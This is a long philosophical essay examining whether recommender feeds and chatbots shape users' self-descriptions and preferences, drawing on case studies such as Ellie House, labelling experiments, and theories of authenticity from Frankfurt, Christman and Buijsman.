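Amazon's Halo health band estimated its wearer's emotional state from his tone of voice. Suppose the band classifies a man as angry, and he announces that he must be angry because of the band's reading. In *Listening to Algorithms*, Casey Doyle (2024) argues that something is wrong with this.

According to Brown, Doyle's argument starts from the fact that such algorithms generalise about groups, as an insurer does when it sets premiums for young drivers. What a person believes, wants and intends to do is up to her. If she settles these questions by looking at statistics about people like her, she treats them as though they were not up to her, and so gives up "the job of making up our own minds". Doyle compares this with the use of predictive algorithms in criminal law. Critics say that using these algorithms means condemning a defendant for belonging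 to a group, and that he is entitled to be treated as an exception to generalisations about that group.

The argument is most convincing for intentions and values. If a band reported to the nurse that she intended to move to Leeds before she had decided anything, there would be no intention for it to detect. The argument is less convincing for anger, because a man can be shouting and not realise he is angry, even when everyone else in the room does.

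Doyle's argument covers only pure deference, in which someone takes the algorithm's output at face value instead of weighing it with everything else she knows. Brown replies that people often use recommendations differently, and gives the invented case of Hao, a bisexual man in his mid-forties who has been with his wife since his early twenties. She and some of his friends know that he is attracted to men, but this attraction has never played much part in his life. He notices that his social media feed contains a lot of content for LGBTQ+ people, and concludes that his online behavior must resemble theirs. He begins to want to present himself as part of that community and to explore his bisexuality.

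Something similar happened to Ellie House, a BBC journalist. Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". House came to realise she was bisexual. In Brown's view, the recommendations raised questions, such as "Could I be bisexual?", that only House and Hao could answer, and neither let the software decide for them.

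Brown also defends reasoning from groups. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that someone deciding whether to have a child can sensibly ask how people with similar lives and personalities have found parenthood. L. A. Paul disagrees, because becoming a parent may change what a person cares about. Even if Pettigrew is right, a prospective parent can learn from the statistics only what she would probably enjoy, and she still has to decide what to do.

 

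Brown's reply to Doyle seems fair, and it doesn't refute the fourth premise. Hao answered the question himself, but his feed had led him to ask it. People who wrote with a slanted assistant also judged each suggestion for themselves, and their opinions still moved towards its side. A system can therefore help form what someone wants without her deferring to it, as long as it influences which questions she considers and when.

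### The wrong explanation

Hao might also be mistaken about his feed. Brown supposes that Hao and Jing live in the Castro, a San Francisco neighbourhood with a large LGBTQ+ population, and that the system chose the content because of their address. Hao's belief that he behaves like a member of the LGBTQ+ community would then be unfounded. This mistake may not harm him much, because he already knew that he was bisexual and can still ask himself what that means to him.

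Brown's other invented case turns out worse. Farah grew up in a conservative Muslim family and now thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim. She notices that much of her feed is for conservative Muslim women and concludes that she acts like a conservative, whatever she had believed about her views. The thought annoys her, so she makes more effort to spend time with progressive friends and sees less of her conservative relatives. But the system was mainly responding to the fact that she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents, so the conservative side of herself that she is struggling against may not exist.

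She might still be happier for it, but her reason is bad. Brown compares a recommendation without an explanation to a man telling his partner to take a new job without saying why. If he adds that she would make a great manager, or that she would halve her commute, she can judge whether he is right and whether it matters to her. Hao and Farah have to supply the reasons themselves, and research on how people explain their feeds suggests that people often get these reasons wrong.

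### Was it there all along?

A realist about the self would say that House was already bisexual before the algorithms showed her the videos, just as a man is already short-sighted before an optician tells him so. The New World's *Everyday philosophy on knowing yourself* takes this view, saying that the algorithms picked up on signs she had missed.

The realist is probably right about House's attraction to women, but Hacking's two claims about autism suggest a reply about the rest. A trait can exist for years before it becomes a way for someone to live. Hao already knew that he was attracted to men, but his wish to be public about it and explore it was new. If he had never considered how public he wanted to be, that wish may not have existed earlier, although the realist can answer that he had it without noticing. On the constitutive reading, then, the fourth premise depends on the first,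 that some preferences are open beforehand.

Farah's case gives the realist a better objection. Her new wish to avoid her relatives rests on a false belief about why she saw certain posts, so it is a derived preference. If someone explained about Whitechapel and the wish disappeared, the feed would have affected her much as a false rumour might. Taylor can reply that reinterpreting a feeling can change the feeling itself, so correcting the mistake may not return her to where she started. After six months she may also have new friends and other reasons for keeping her distance. The realist's explanation covers many cases, perhaps including most of the dramatic ones, but it does not cover a person who was still making up her mind.

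*Better than they know themselves* (Razinsky 2023) questions whether algorithms could know people better than people know themselves. It argues that algorithms may outperform a person's self-knowledge but miss how her relation to herself helps to make her who she is. This fits what Taylor and Moran say. Razinsky also argues that people's failures to understand themselves are essential to being a subject, so knowledge that bypassed those failures would not be knowledge of the person at all. This goes too far, because the wife who noticed her husband's jealousy before he did knew him better as a result.

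### Who does the adopting?

Another objection is that adopting a description is still the person's own act. Brown partly agrees, saying that Hao and House drew their own conclusions and that the recommendation to explore their sexuality ultimately came from themselves. The listener could have laughed at the label "bluegrass traditionalist" and deleted the message.

That is true, but the premise is only that AI systems help. A teacher who tells a shy pupil that she has a gift for argument may help make her a lawyer, even though the pupil chose to believe it. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* lists the power to reshape users' identities as one of three ways recommenders may limit autonomy, separate from manipulation. It also holds that recommenders can help their users.

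According to relational accounts of the self, people become who they are through their dealings with others, so a want can be someone's own even if it did not start inside her. Brown gives the example of a mother whose brash son wants to be an oncologist. She asks him how he would feel about breaking bad news to patients several times a month, and he may learn more about himself from her question than from a week of introspection. Brown thinks a recommender system can do something similar, and may detect things that friends miss, because people do not tell their friends everything they watch.

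The comparison has limits. *The Intercepted Self* points out that an AI assistant acting on someone's behalf, unlike a human assistant, has no position of its own and exists only in relation to the user's situation. The son knows his mother and what she wants for him, so he can discount her advice accordingly, but he cannot do this with a feed. Relational accounts show that outside help is compatible with being oneself, but they do not show that software helps in the same way a mother does.

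Narrative accounts give more detail about what adopting a description involves. Marya Schechtman, in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), argues that a person makes herself who she is by understanding her life as an unfolding story. An app can offer the listener a description to add to that story, but she has to connect it with her past, perhaps by recalling her grandfather's records. The description then affects what she wants next, because some ways of continuing the story now fit better than others. Schechtman also requires the story to agree with basic facts about the world, so Farah's friends have a reason to correct her, because her story includes a discovery about her own behaviour that she never made.

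### Sorting without speaking to anyone

The Belgian legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy raises a different difficulty by arguing that profiling governs people without forming them as subjects. She and Thomas Berns call this way of governing algorithmic governmentality. Organisations collect huge amounts of data, use software to find correlations in it, and use the resulting profiles to anticipate what people will do and adjust their surroundings. The term comes from Foucault, but Rouvroy thinks the process differs from the ones he described. A schoolboy who sat the examination Foucault described knew the norm and how he compared with it. A profile, however, combines fragments of many people's behaviour, and nobody has to say who they are or what they might become.

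*Epistemic media and critical knowledge about the self* makes the related point that digital platforms, unlike earlier media, exclude self-reflection from the knowledge they create about people. A psychoanalyst also claims to see what a patient cannot, but she tells him what she sees and waits for his response.

If Rouvroy is right, recommenders do not supply descriptions, and the second step of the argument fails for them. This is a good objection in most cases. The man with the feud feed has never wondered how the app classifies him. The app changed him by showing him feuds, which supports the second premise of the main argument but not the fourth.

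But people can feel addressed when nobody is addressing them. The Black Netflix users saw a judgment about their race in a set of correlations, and Farah saw one about her faith. Baumer and colleagues (2024) study how people's subjectivities take shape through algorithms. Here the user comes up with the description and the feed only prompts it, so the system has less control over the result than a psychiatrist has over a diagnosis. Rouvroy's objection also has little force against chatbots, which speak to their users directly, ask them who they are and answer when they disagree.

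### More control, fewer surprises

Brown wants recommenders to support two parts of authenticity: acting on desires one endorses and understanding oneself. Better controls should help with the first. Platforms could survey users about what they want to see and rank posts accordingly. Francis Fukuyama has proposed "middleware", independent services that would filter a platform's content by rules users choose. A user might pick a filter run by a coalition of universities, for example. A conversational recommender would let users say what they want in ordinary words. Nick Schuster and Seth Lazar favour language-model assistants that would find content according to users' stated preferences. Many users ignore existing controls, but Brown notes that the evidence for this concerns simple buttons such as "See fewer posts like this".

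Explanations should help with self-understanding. Telling Hao that "users like you" enjoyed a video would not be enough, because he needs to know whether "like you" refers to his behaviour or his address, and how much each counted. Engineers can build a model that people can interpret from the start, or add explanations later to a model that people cannot interpret. Explanations added later reveal little about how the model works, so they might give Farah a plausible reason that was not the real one. Intuitive explanations also become harder to produce as models become more complex.

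Brown admits that the two aims can conflict. If Spotify had always asked House what she wanted before suggesting anything, she would probably never have asked for sapphic music, and would have missed the prompt that made her think. But Brown argues that controls prevent such prompts only when they remove or hide the comparisons a system makes between users. Someone who asks for ten random cooking articles from *The New York Times* every day gets no such comparison, but the recommender could offer to tell her about other people who enjoy those articles. A recommender could also tell Hao that he often engages with content popular with the LGBTQ+ community, and ask whether he would like more.

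That question would prevent some mistakes like Farah's. It would also give Hao a named category, which his old feed never did, so it might influence him more than the feed did. The company would have to choose which comparison to mention. Hao may resemble LGBTQ+ users, residents of the Castro and men who have recently taken up running, and each of these true descriptions would prompt him to ask a different question about himself. Few people would read a complete list, and a company that ranks by engagement has a reason to pick whichever description keeps him looking.

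## What people conclude about themselves from feeds and chatbots

The fourth premise requires people to adopt the descriptions AI systems give them because the systems supplied them. If the bluegrass listener would have stopped liking drum kits that February anyway, the label "bluegrass traditionalist" didn't cause the change. Many people say they learned something about who they were from a feed. A few researchers have gone beyond such reports by assigning descriptions at random, which makes it easier to tell whether the descriptions had an effect.

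### Feeds that seemed to know first

Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual, says she had never searched for LGBTQ+ content. According to PinkNews' *Netflix, Spotify and TikTok ‘knew journalist was bisexual before she did’* (2023), Netflix began recommending sapphic content to her months before she recognised her sexuality, and bisexual creators also filled her TikTok feed.

House does not think the apps made her bisexual. INTO's *Netflix probably knows your sexuality even before you do* quotes her as saying Netflix hadn't "turned" her gay but seemed to know something she was "still figuring out". She later investigated how such recommendations work for a podcast. Global Player's *Did big tech know I was gay before I did?* describes her conversations with LGBTQ people around the world who have mixed feelings about the risks and rewards of being queer online.

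A realist would say the apps had picked up a real pattern, perhaps from what House finished or skipped. She may also have been half wondering already, and so noticed lesbian storylines that other viewers scrolled past and remembered them after coming out. Or the recommendations may have prompted the realisation, as Brown's reading of her case suggests. The recommendations came before the realisation, but her interest could have begun before both.

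We also hear such stories selectively. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Netflix recommends films about lesbian couples to 100,000 women, and that 5,000 of them would have come to see themselves as bisexual that year whatever Netflix showed them. Even if the films have no effect, those 5,000 can say that Netflix knew before they did, while the other 95,000 have no such story to tell.

The singer Sarah Barrios made a stronger claim in a short song she posted in 2021, which ends "TikTok made me gay". Heggestad, in *Coming Out through Algorithms*, reports that the song drew more than 5,000 comments, most of them agreeing. One commenter was "questioning everything because of TikTok", while another objected that "that's not how it works". In the same song, though, Barrios sings that she always knew she wasn't straight. By her own account, then, the app helped her decide what to call herself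 but had much less to do with whom she was attracted to.

Heggestad argues that such cause-and-effect claims leave out everyone else involved, including the users, who accept some recommendations and ignore others. He also points out that people who come out to their families sometimes hear that everybody had already guessed. A sister who guessed correctly didn't cause what she guessed, and the same could be true of an app. But the app also uses its guess every time someone opens it.

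### Accurate mirrors and home-made theories

An interview study found that teenagers aged 13 to 17 regarded their feeds as reliable pictures of themselves and enjoyed looking at them, according to one of its researchers in The Conversation. One said that after looking up something important, they would see people like themselves having a nice discussion about it. The interviewees wanted feeds that showed what they agreed with.

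Posts that didn't fit rarely troubled these teenagers. They put them down to a glitch or an accidental tap, and scrolled past hoping not to see anything similar again. They did this even with "nasty" or aggressively masculine content, and said that their feeds did not make them reflect on themselves or doubt who they were. On this evidence, Farah, who concluded from her feed that she was behaving like a conservative, would be unusual, because most of these teenagers would have blamed the app.

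The feeds may look accurate partly because the teenagers keep correcting them. A boy who thinks of himself as a skateboarder watches the skateboarding videos and skips the ballet, so the app shows him less ballet. A month later his feed matches his self-image, largely because of his own choices. The feed could still matter by protecting that self-image from challenge, since he might have liked ballet.

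The researcher thinks the teenagers are wrong to feel so safe, citing their vulnerability to distorted self-image. The teenagers' confidence is weak evidence that they are unaffected, since most people who wrote with a slanted assistant didn't notice its effect on them. But interviews cannot show that the teenagers are affected, either.

People interpret a feed according to their beliefs about how it works, which Nadia Karizat and colleagues call "algorithmic folk theories". According to Heggestad's summary of their work, users form these theories from partial knowledge and guesswork, then adapt their behaviour to them. TikTok says its recommendations draw on signals including likes, shares, comments, followed accounts, language and type of phone. Someone who believes that only her likes count will assume her feed reflects only what she has liked. If she then stops liking videos about anxiety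 because she doesn't want the app to classify her as "an anxious person", her mistaken theory has changed her behaviour, and the app uses that change in its recommendations.

People seem less ready to dismiss a description of themselves when it is spelled out. *Adding Insult to Algorithm* (Petro, 2020) reviews two studies in which people looked at the interests and categories that Google or Facebook had assigned to them. Many assumed that even surprising entries must reflect something they had done online, although they couldn't remember doing it. Some tried to justify obvious mistakes, and others were satisfied with an inaccurate entry if it described a quality they would have been proud to have. A teenager can scroll past a stray video, but if she sees herself listed as "interested in opera", she may try to remember what she did to suggest it, because the entry is a claim about her.

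### Flattery, vagueness and conversation

A music app could describe almost any listener as someone who "respects tradition but isn't afraid of something new", and many listeners might feel that the app understood them. Astrologers have long relied on this tendency to accept vague, general descriptions of personality as specially true of oneself, which psychologists call the Barnum or Forer effect.

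*The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) tested how people judge fictitious AI predictions about themselves. Participants who received positive predictions considered them more valid, personal, reliable and useful. So when people say that a chatbot has described them perfectly, that is poor evidence that it detected anything. It is also poor evidence that the chatbot changed them, because a flattering description may just repeat what they already thought.

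People do not always accept a flattering description of themselves. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), participants described their own situations, and an AI rewrote the descriptions from a new perspective, a technique therapists call cognitive reframing. After the rewrite, participants' ratings of how well the text matched their current selves fell by an average of 1.29 points on a five-point scale. The new version came closer to the people they hoped to be but felt less like their own writing. They toned down assertive or overly cheerful phrases until the text fitted how they felt.

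These people were less willing to accept an AI's version of their own stories than the British participants in Röttger and others' study were to accept its version of their political opinions. Most of the British participants preferred the AI's version to their own. The two studies' questions differed, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, a person has lived with her own troubles for longer than she has held a view on a policy proposal, so she has more to check a description against. A text that sounds like the person she would like to become might influence her later, perhaps by giving her something to aim for, but ratings of a text cannot show that.

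People's descriptions of themselves can develop gradually in conversation with a chatbot. *Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025) compares telling one's story to a chatbot with writing it in a notebook. Both involve choosing details and deciding what they mean, but only the chatbot replies, and its replies can shape the story much as a friend's would. Some people prefer to tell a chatbot things that embarrass them, so no friend may ever hear that story and question it. This argument is conceptual, but it is more plausible because people in the Claude conversations asked for verdicts on their relationships.

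A chatbot may change how people see themselves without describing them. In one randomised experiment, people discussed personal topics with a chatbot that had GPT-4o's default personality. Afterwards, their descriptions of their own traits had moved towards the chatbot's measured traits, and the longer they had talked, the closer the match. Their self-descriptions had also become more alike. People who are friendly to a friendly chatbot, for example, may take their own behaviour as evidence that they are friendly. But people who already resemble the chatbot may enjoy talking to it for longer, so the link with conversation length is weaker evidence of its influence than the randomised comparison. Whether these changes last even a week is a separate question.

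### Descriptions handed out at random

Assigning descriptions at random addresses two of the rival explanations, that the system detected a real pattern and that people were already questioning themselves.

In *Algorithmic mirrors*, French (2018) gave each of 117 women a career recommendation that supposedly came from her Facebook activity. Some got stereotypically feminine careers, such as nurse or librarian, and others got stereotypically masculine ones, such as lawyer or chief executive. The women with masculine recommendations then rated themselves as more masculine, more confident and better at leading.

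The comparison does not show whether "chief executive" raised women's opinion of themselves or "librarian" lowered it. French also found that, among the women with masculine recommendations, those who thought the recommendation reflected something about themselves rated their leadership higher than those who attributed it to outside causes. But a woman who already considers herself a leader will find it easier to believe that the recommendation reflects her. Simply picturing herself as a chief executive may also make a woman feel more like a leader, whether or not she thinks an algorithm chose the job for her.

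Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) argue in *An Audience of One* that an advert can act as an "implied social label" when people believe an advertiser chose it because of their behaviour. A woman who thinks her browsing led to an advert for a smart restaurant may infer that somebody considers her sophisticated. In the first of four studies, 188 students spent ten minutes online and then all saw the same advert for an invented restaurant, Eatery 21, which promised "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told some students that the advert was based on their browsing, told others that it was based on details such as age and gender, and gave the rest no explanation.

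Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Can Behavioural Targeting Affect How We Think About Ourselves?* gives the average scores, all on scales from 1 to 7.

| Advert | What people rated | Thought the advert was based on their behaviour | Comparison groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | How likely they were to buy a discount voucher | 4.18 | 3.39 (age and gender), 3.56 (no targeting) |
| Luxury watch | How sophisticated they were | 5.15 | 4.36 (no targeting), 4.54 (no targeting, but already thinking about sophistication) |
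| Environmentally friendly speaker | How green they were | 4.71 | 4.44 (no targeting) |

The watch study, with 197 people, tested whether merely having sophistication in mind could explain French's result. People whom the researchers had prompted to think about sophistication scored 0.61 points lower than those who believed the advert was meant for them, so having it in mind was not enough. In the restaurant study, an advert chosen for a person's age and gender had no such effect, so the label has to come from something the person did.

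A description also has to be believable. The fourth study asked 269 adults about their interest in outdoor pursuits, then showed them a hot chocolate advert set either outdoors or indoors. Outdoor enthusiasts who thought the outdoor version had been chosen for them rated themselves 6.32 for outdoorsiness, the highest score of any group. Among people with little interest in the outdoors, those who saw the indoor version scored 2.23 if they thought it was based on their behaviour and 3.71 if they didn't. According to Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016), adverts for outdoor products had no effect on people with no interest in the outdoors. In The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too*, the researchers give the example of someone who searches for "how to microwave dinner", who they say will not suddenly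 feel like a gourmet.

Labels worked best when they exaggerated a trait people already had, so a system that detects traits accurately should also be better at strengthening them. This makes it harder to treat detection and influence as competing explanations. For example, a system might lead an occasional hiker to think of herself as an outdoor person, and someone who saw only the result would conclude that it had detected how she already saw herself.

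The effect is also relevant to manipulation, because it depended on people knowing, or thinking they knew, why they were seeing the advert. Summers and colleagues suspect that AdChoices, the small blue icon that marks adverts based on people's online behaviour, may help to produce the effect. The notes on the labelled playlist would also describe to the listener what kind of listener she is, so this openness could strengthen the playlist's influence on her self-image. But the participants in these experiments were deceived, since nobody had matched the adverts to anything they did.

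### A partial replication

In the closest thing to a replication, a master's thesis, Petro tested whether unflattering adverts work in the same way. Students downloaded their Instagram data and submitted it, supposedly to train a new advertising system, and Petro deleted it unread. Four groups then saw an advert for ClassPass, a fitness app, with one of two captions. One encouraged them not to let the quarantine interrupt their workouts, and the other told them to put the chips down and get off the couch. Petro told some of these students that the system had matched the advert to their data, and others that it had failed to read the data and was picking adverts at random. A fifth group saw no adverts. All the students then rated how happy they were with their appearance on a scale from 1 to 4.

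Whether students thought the flattering advert was personal or random made little difference, with averages of 2.37 and 2.30 respectively. For the rude advert, the averages were 2.01 and 2.62, a gap of about 0.85 standard deviations. That would be a remarkably large effect for one caption, about seven times the shift in political opinion that X's algorithm produced in seven weeks.

This result is still doubtful. The students who saw no adverts averaged 2.35, and no other group differed significantly from them. Part of the gap came from students who felt better than usual about their looks after a random insult, which nobody had predicted. Students told that the rude advert was personal did not see it as any more personal than the others did, so it is unclear what the experiment changed. Each group had only about two dozen people. Of the 298 students who started, 145 handed over their data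 and 120 were analysed. Students willing to share their Instagram history may also be more trusting of algorithms than most.

The thesis doesn't refute Summers and colleagues, since it used a different trait and a vaguer link to people's behaviour. But it doesn't support their finding that people come to see themselves as flattering labels describe them, and the evidence for its own positive result is weak.

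### From a new self-image to a new want

In *Becoming oneself online*, Marin (2025) adopts a definition of self-transformation that includes changes in how someone sees herself, even if her character stays the same. By that definition, the students who felt more sophisticated after seeing a watch advert were transformed, at least briefly. Psychologists are more cautious. Petro explains that they distinguish a fairly stable core self-concept from a working one, which shifts with whatever a situation brings to mind, and that experiments like this one usually measure the working self-concept. Such experiments therefore usually don't show the lasting change that the causal reading of production requires.

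Summers and colleagues came closest to showing that a new self-image changes what people want. Participants who thought the advert for a green product was based on their behaviour became more interested in giving money to an environmental charity, which the advert had not mentioned. The researchers attribute this to participants coming to see themselves as greener. That is plausible, and it fits an older study in which people who were called "charitable" after donating were more likely to give again. But the researchers randomised only what participants believed about the advert, not how green they felt, so something else about the advert could have affected their self-image and their generosity separately. Their interest in the charity may also have faded by the next day.

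There is fair evidence that a description people attribute to an algorithm can change how they describe themselves a few minutes later, if they find it believable. None of these studies shows that such a description changed anyone's preferences weeks later. The stories about sexuality concern much deeper changes but provide the weakest evidence of cause, and an experiment that told randomly chosen people they are gay would be hard to justify.

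A music company could use bluegrass to test whether labeling listeners changes what they choose. It would pick 4,000 people who listen to old and new bluegrass bands about equally. It would tell a quarter of them that their listening makes them "traditionalists" and a quarter that it makes them "explorers", labels that sound equally flattering and fit equally well. Another quarter would get one of the two labels with a note saying that the app chose it at random, and the rest would get no message. The app would go on recommending the same mix of music to everyone. Two months later, each listener would choose a free ticket to see either a string band that plays songs from the 1940s or a newer group with a drummer.

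If the traditionalists chose the string band more often than the explorers did, neither flattery nor a real difference in taste could explain it. If listeners who knew their label was random showed the same gap, the words alone would be enough to cause it, whether or not listeners believed the label described them. The company could also tell half of the traditionalists after a month that their label had been a coin toss. Those who then went back to choosing evenly would have wanted the string band only because they believed they were traditionalists. If both halves still chose the string band, the label would have started a taste that no longer depended on believing it.

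## When a preference shaped by AI is still the person's own

Hannah is in the last year of a chemistry degree and has no idea what to do afterwards. In September she asks a chatbot to check her lab reports, and by November she is telling it about her week. It remarks that she seems to enjoy arguing over exact wording and asks whether she has considered patent law, which she hasn't. Over the winter it explains the work, compares salaries and answers her doubts. By June she has turned down a place to train as a teacher, which her mother has been for thirty years, and wants to be a patent lawyer more than she has ever wanted any job.

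Suppose Hannah would never have formed this ambition without the chatbot. The chatbot then produced it in the causal sense, but the ambition may still be authentic, or defensibly her own. Its outside origin can't settle whether it is authentic, because most wants come from other people, as Hayek pointed out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the requirements for governing oneself into competence, which includes reasoning and self-control, and authenticity. A person can govern herself in general and still fail in one respect, like a smoker who cannot quit. Hannah is a competent adult, so only the authenticity of this one ambition is in doubt.

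### Wanting to want it

For Harry Frankfurt, whether a desire is a person's own depends on how it relates to her other present desires. Hannah wants to be a patent lawyer. If she also wants to act on that desire, she has what Frankfurt called a second-order volition. He wrote in 1971 that a person exercises freedom of the will in "securing the conformity of his will to his second-order volitions". He later added that she must identify with the desire wholeheartedly.

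This test works well when someone has a desire she wishes she didn't have. Suppose all the talk about salaries had left Hannah craving money, and she filled in law applications while wishing that something else moved her. She would be like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and we could see what was wrong without knowing anything about the chatbot. In fact Hannah is delighted with her ambition, so by Frankfurt's test it is hers.

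The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song found conflicts of this kind on a large scale in *Digital Addiction* (2022), an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. They gave some participants an optional tool for limiting their daily time on particular apps. Of these, 78% kept using limits tight enough to restrict their use, and screen time fell by an average of 22 minutes a day. The economists also paid some participants to use social media less for a few weeks. They kept using it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that their earlier use had partly been a habit.

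People who set limits wanted to scroll and also wanted something to stop them. By Frankfurt's test, some of their scrolling went against their own will. But the experiment shows only that scrolling conflicted with desires they already had, such as a wish for free evenings, not that the apps gave anyone a new taste. A man who limits himself to half an hour a day of videos about feuding chefs may still love watching them. Someone who welcomes a preference that software produced has no reason to set a limit, so a study of limits will miss people like Hannah, who would not restrict her chatbot.

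Endorsement also gives the wrong answer when people disapprove of desires that are their own. In *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, Killmister calls this authentic alienation. She argues that theories based on endorsement have trouble with it, and suggests that the experience is familiar. A teacher's daughter might be embarrassed to want a lawyer's salary and status, even though she has wanted both since she was twelve.

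### When the standards have changed as well

By June, Hannah also judges careers differently. In September she would have asked whether a job helped people she knew. The chatbot kept asking whether each option would stretch her, and now she asks that too. When she considers whether she is glad to want patent law, she finds that she is, because it would stretch her. But she got that standard from the same chatbot that shaped the preference, so her approval is not an independent check on it.

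If an AI system has influenced both a person's desire and the standards she uses to assess it, her approval cannot show that the desire is her own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* gives the extreme case of a hypnotist who interferes with someone's second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. Requiring her to approve of her approval starts an endless series, because each approval needs another. If the series stops at something she never approved, her authority over herself seems to rest on something that isn't hers.

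Frankfurt replied that the series can end when a person commits herself without reservation and sees no reason to deliberate further. She may still be mistaken, as anyone who makes a decision may be. This is a fair answer to the worry about an endless series, but it helps less in deciding whether Hannah's preference is her own. She has no reservations because the chatbot answered each one as it came up, and she would feel equally sure whether its answers were good or it had simply kept answering until she stopped objecting.

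Still, the chatbot did not replace all her standards. She still dislikes dishonesty and wants to live near her friends. If patent law is also compatible with these, her approval is some evidence that the preference is her own. The problem becomes more serious when one system advises her about everything. *The Intercepted Self* describes a hypothetical AI that picks someone's restaurant meal, and their outfit for a date with a partner chosen by the same or a similar system. A person who lived that way would have few standards that the system had no chance to influence.

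### Learning where the desire came from

The philosopher John Christman thinks that whether a desire is a person's own depends partly on how it was formed. Suppose Hannah learns that a law school pays the chatbot's owner for every student it sends, and that this is why the chatbot suggested patent law in November. She might feel used and lose her enthusiasm. If she learned instead that the suggestion came only from the way she argued about her lab reports, she probably wouldn't mind. In June she would have been equally glad of her ambition in either case, so we can distinguish the two cases with a historical test but not with Frankfurt's.

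Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions that Christman proposed in 1991. Applied to Hannah, they are:

1. She did not resist the desire as it developed, or would not have resisted it if she had paid attention to how it was developing.
2. Her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

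The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a problem with applying these conditions to people who endorse a desire but object to how they were made to develop it. For example, a boy might fight his parents over every piano lesson but love to play at thirty. By the 1991 conditions, he is not autonomous in wanting to play, which seems wrong. In his 2009 book, Christman asks whether the person is alienated from the trait itself, meaning "feeling constrained by the trait and wanting decidedly to repudiate it" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Politics of Persons*). The pianist can resent his lessons all his life and still not be alienated from his desire to play, because he doesn't want to repudiate it.

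Christman requires only that people would not feel alienated from their preferences if they reflected on them, not that they have actually done so. He wants citizens with deep and unquestioned loyalties to count as autonomous, so that others have to take their commitments seriously. His reviewer finds this test too weak because someone who had never asked what makes a life good could pass it. The test also lets other people decide how someone would react, which was the problem with Lukes's account of real interests.

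Chatbots make it easier to find out how someone actually reacts to seeing how a preference formed. Hannah still has her messages from the winter on her phone, so she can read how her ambition grew. She could never do that with twenty years of her mother's remarks. The messages don't show why the model wrote what it did, and users of a video feed usually have much less to read.

Considering how a preference was formed only partly solves the problem of altered standards. Christman's second condition excludes cases where someone didn't resist because exhaustion or hypnosis inhibited their reflection. But the chatbot got Hannah to reflect more than she ever had, and supplied the terms in which she did it. We could exclude anything that distorts reflection, but we would then have to say which influences distort it and which improve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*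 (2002) warns that this is very hard to do without assuming the idea of self-government that the test is supposed to explain. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, Gerald Dworkin's theory has a similar problem, because it requires reflection to be free of "unacceptable social conditioning".

The history gives Hannah new evidence, but she weighs it by the standards she has in June. If months of talk about getting ahead have convinced her that everybody is selling something, the law school's payments may not bother her. Any test that relies on her own verdict has this weakness. She can reduce it by consulting standards that the chatbot had little chance to affect, for instance by talking to her mother or spending a month without the chatbot. But we can't simply defer to her judgment from September, because she knew almost nothing about patent law then.

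### Changes that go unnoticed

Hannah can approve of a change, or object to how it came about, only if she knows that it happened. Buijsman and colleagues (2025) therefore propose the more basic condition that a change in someone's values is authentic only if the person can, at least in principle, become aware of it. Otherwise the person cannot judge whether it fits their practical identity, meaning the central commitments that shape how they see the world, deliberate and act.

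They point out that tests applied only at the moment of decision can miss earlier changes in a person's values. In an example they take from the philosopher Karlan, a hiring manager who cares about fairness uses a program to cut 250 applicants to five or six. If the program is biased, she acts against her own values without knowing it. But suppose she has used such programs for years and has slowly stopped caring about fairness. Her decision now fits her values, so a test applied only at that moment would not reveal a problem.

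The awareness condition works well in that case. It would also apply if Hannah's chatbot had never argued against teaching but had always described it as a duty and law as an adventure. She might stop admiring teachers without realising it, and so never ask whether the change fits who she thinks she is.

The condition is less convincing when applied to ordinary life. A woman moves from Naples to Hamburg, and ten years later lateness annoys her. She never noticed the change, and few people would call her punctuality inauthentic. Buijsman and colleagues could reply that she could have noticed it in principle, but Hannah could have noticed hers too, by comparing an old diary with a new one. If that is enough to meet the condition, it excludes very little. A stricter version, requiring that people be likely to notice, would exclude many of the preferences they form while growing up.

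Buijsman and colleagues support their worry with the earlier experiments on slanted writing assistants and biased tissue labels, and with the simulated news app. They add that people who had more trust in the AI behind the labels also made more errors. None of this work showed anyone's values changing. Buijsman and colleagues call the evidence "emerging", and they only postulate that unnoticed shifts build up gradually.

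They also draw on Kidd and Birhane's (2023) suggestion that an AI's biases might last because people consult these systems when they are curious and uncertain, and an answer they get then may be hard to dislodge later. On this account, Hannah would have been open to lasting influence that winter, because she asked about careers when she had no view of her own. The mechanism is plausible, but it would apply equally to a careers adviser's answers.

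### Is an unnoticed change a problem in itself?

In *Inauthentic Value Shifts*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026) respond to two criticisms Aboodi made of their 2025 paper. The first is that inauthentic shifts in values may be a problem when manipulation causes them, but are not a separate problem. The second is that the concern with authenticity and autonomy is peculiar to WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) cultures.

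The 2025 paper gives the first criticism some support. In it, Buijsman and colleagues described the slow erosion of someone's values as an especially worrying type of manipulation. They argued that taking the AI away may restore a lost skill, but that changed values are harder to detect and repair, and the person may resist the repair because she now has two conflicting sets of values. If every inauthentic shift were manipulation, a theory of manipulation would be enough. In their reply, subtitled *More than Manipulation*, Buijsman and colleagues maintain that alienation from one's identity is a problem that designers of AI systems must consider.

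An accidentally slanted chatbot is a good test of who is right, because several accounts would not call it manipulative. Suppose a quirk of its training text made Hannah's chatbot describe teaching so drearily. She might be horrified to discover in July that she had stopped admiring her mother's work. A walker whose compass is thrown off by iron in the rocks is lost, even though nobody tricked her. This favours Buijsman and colleagues, because Hannah has grounds to object to the change even if nobody is to blame for it.

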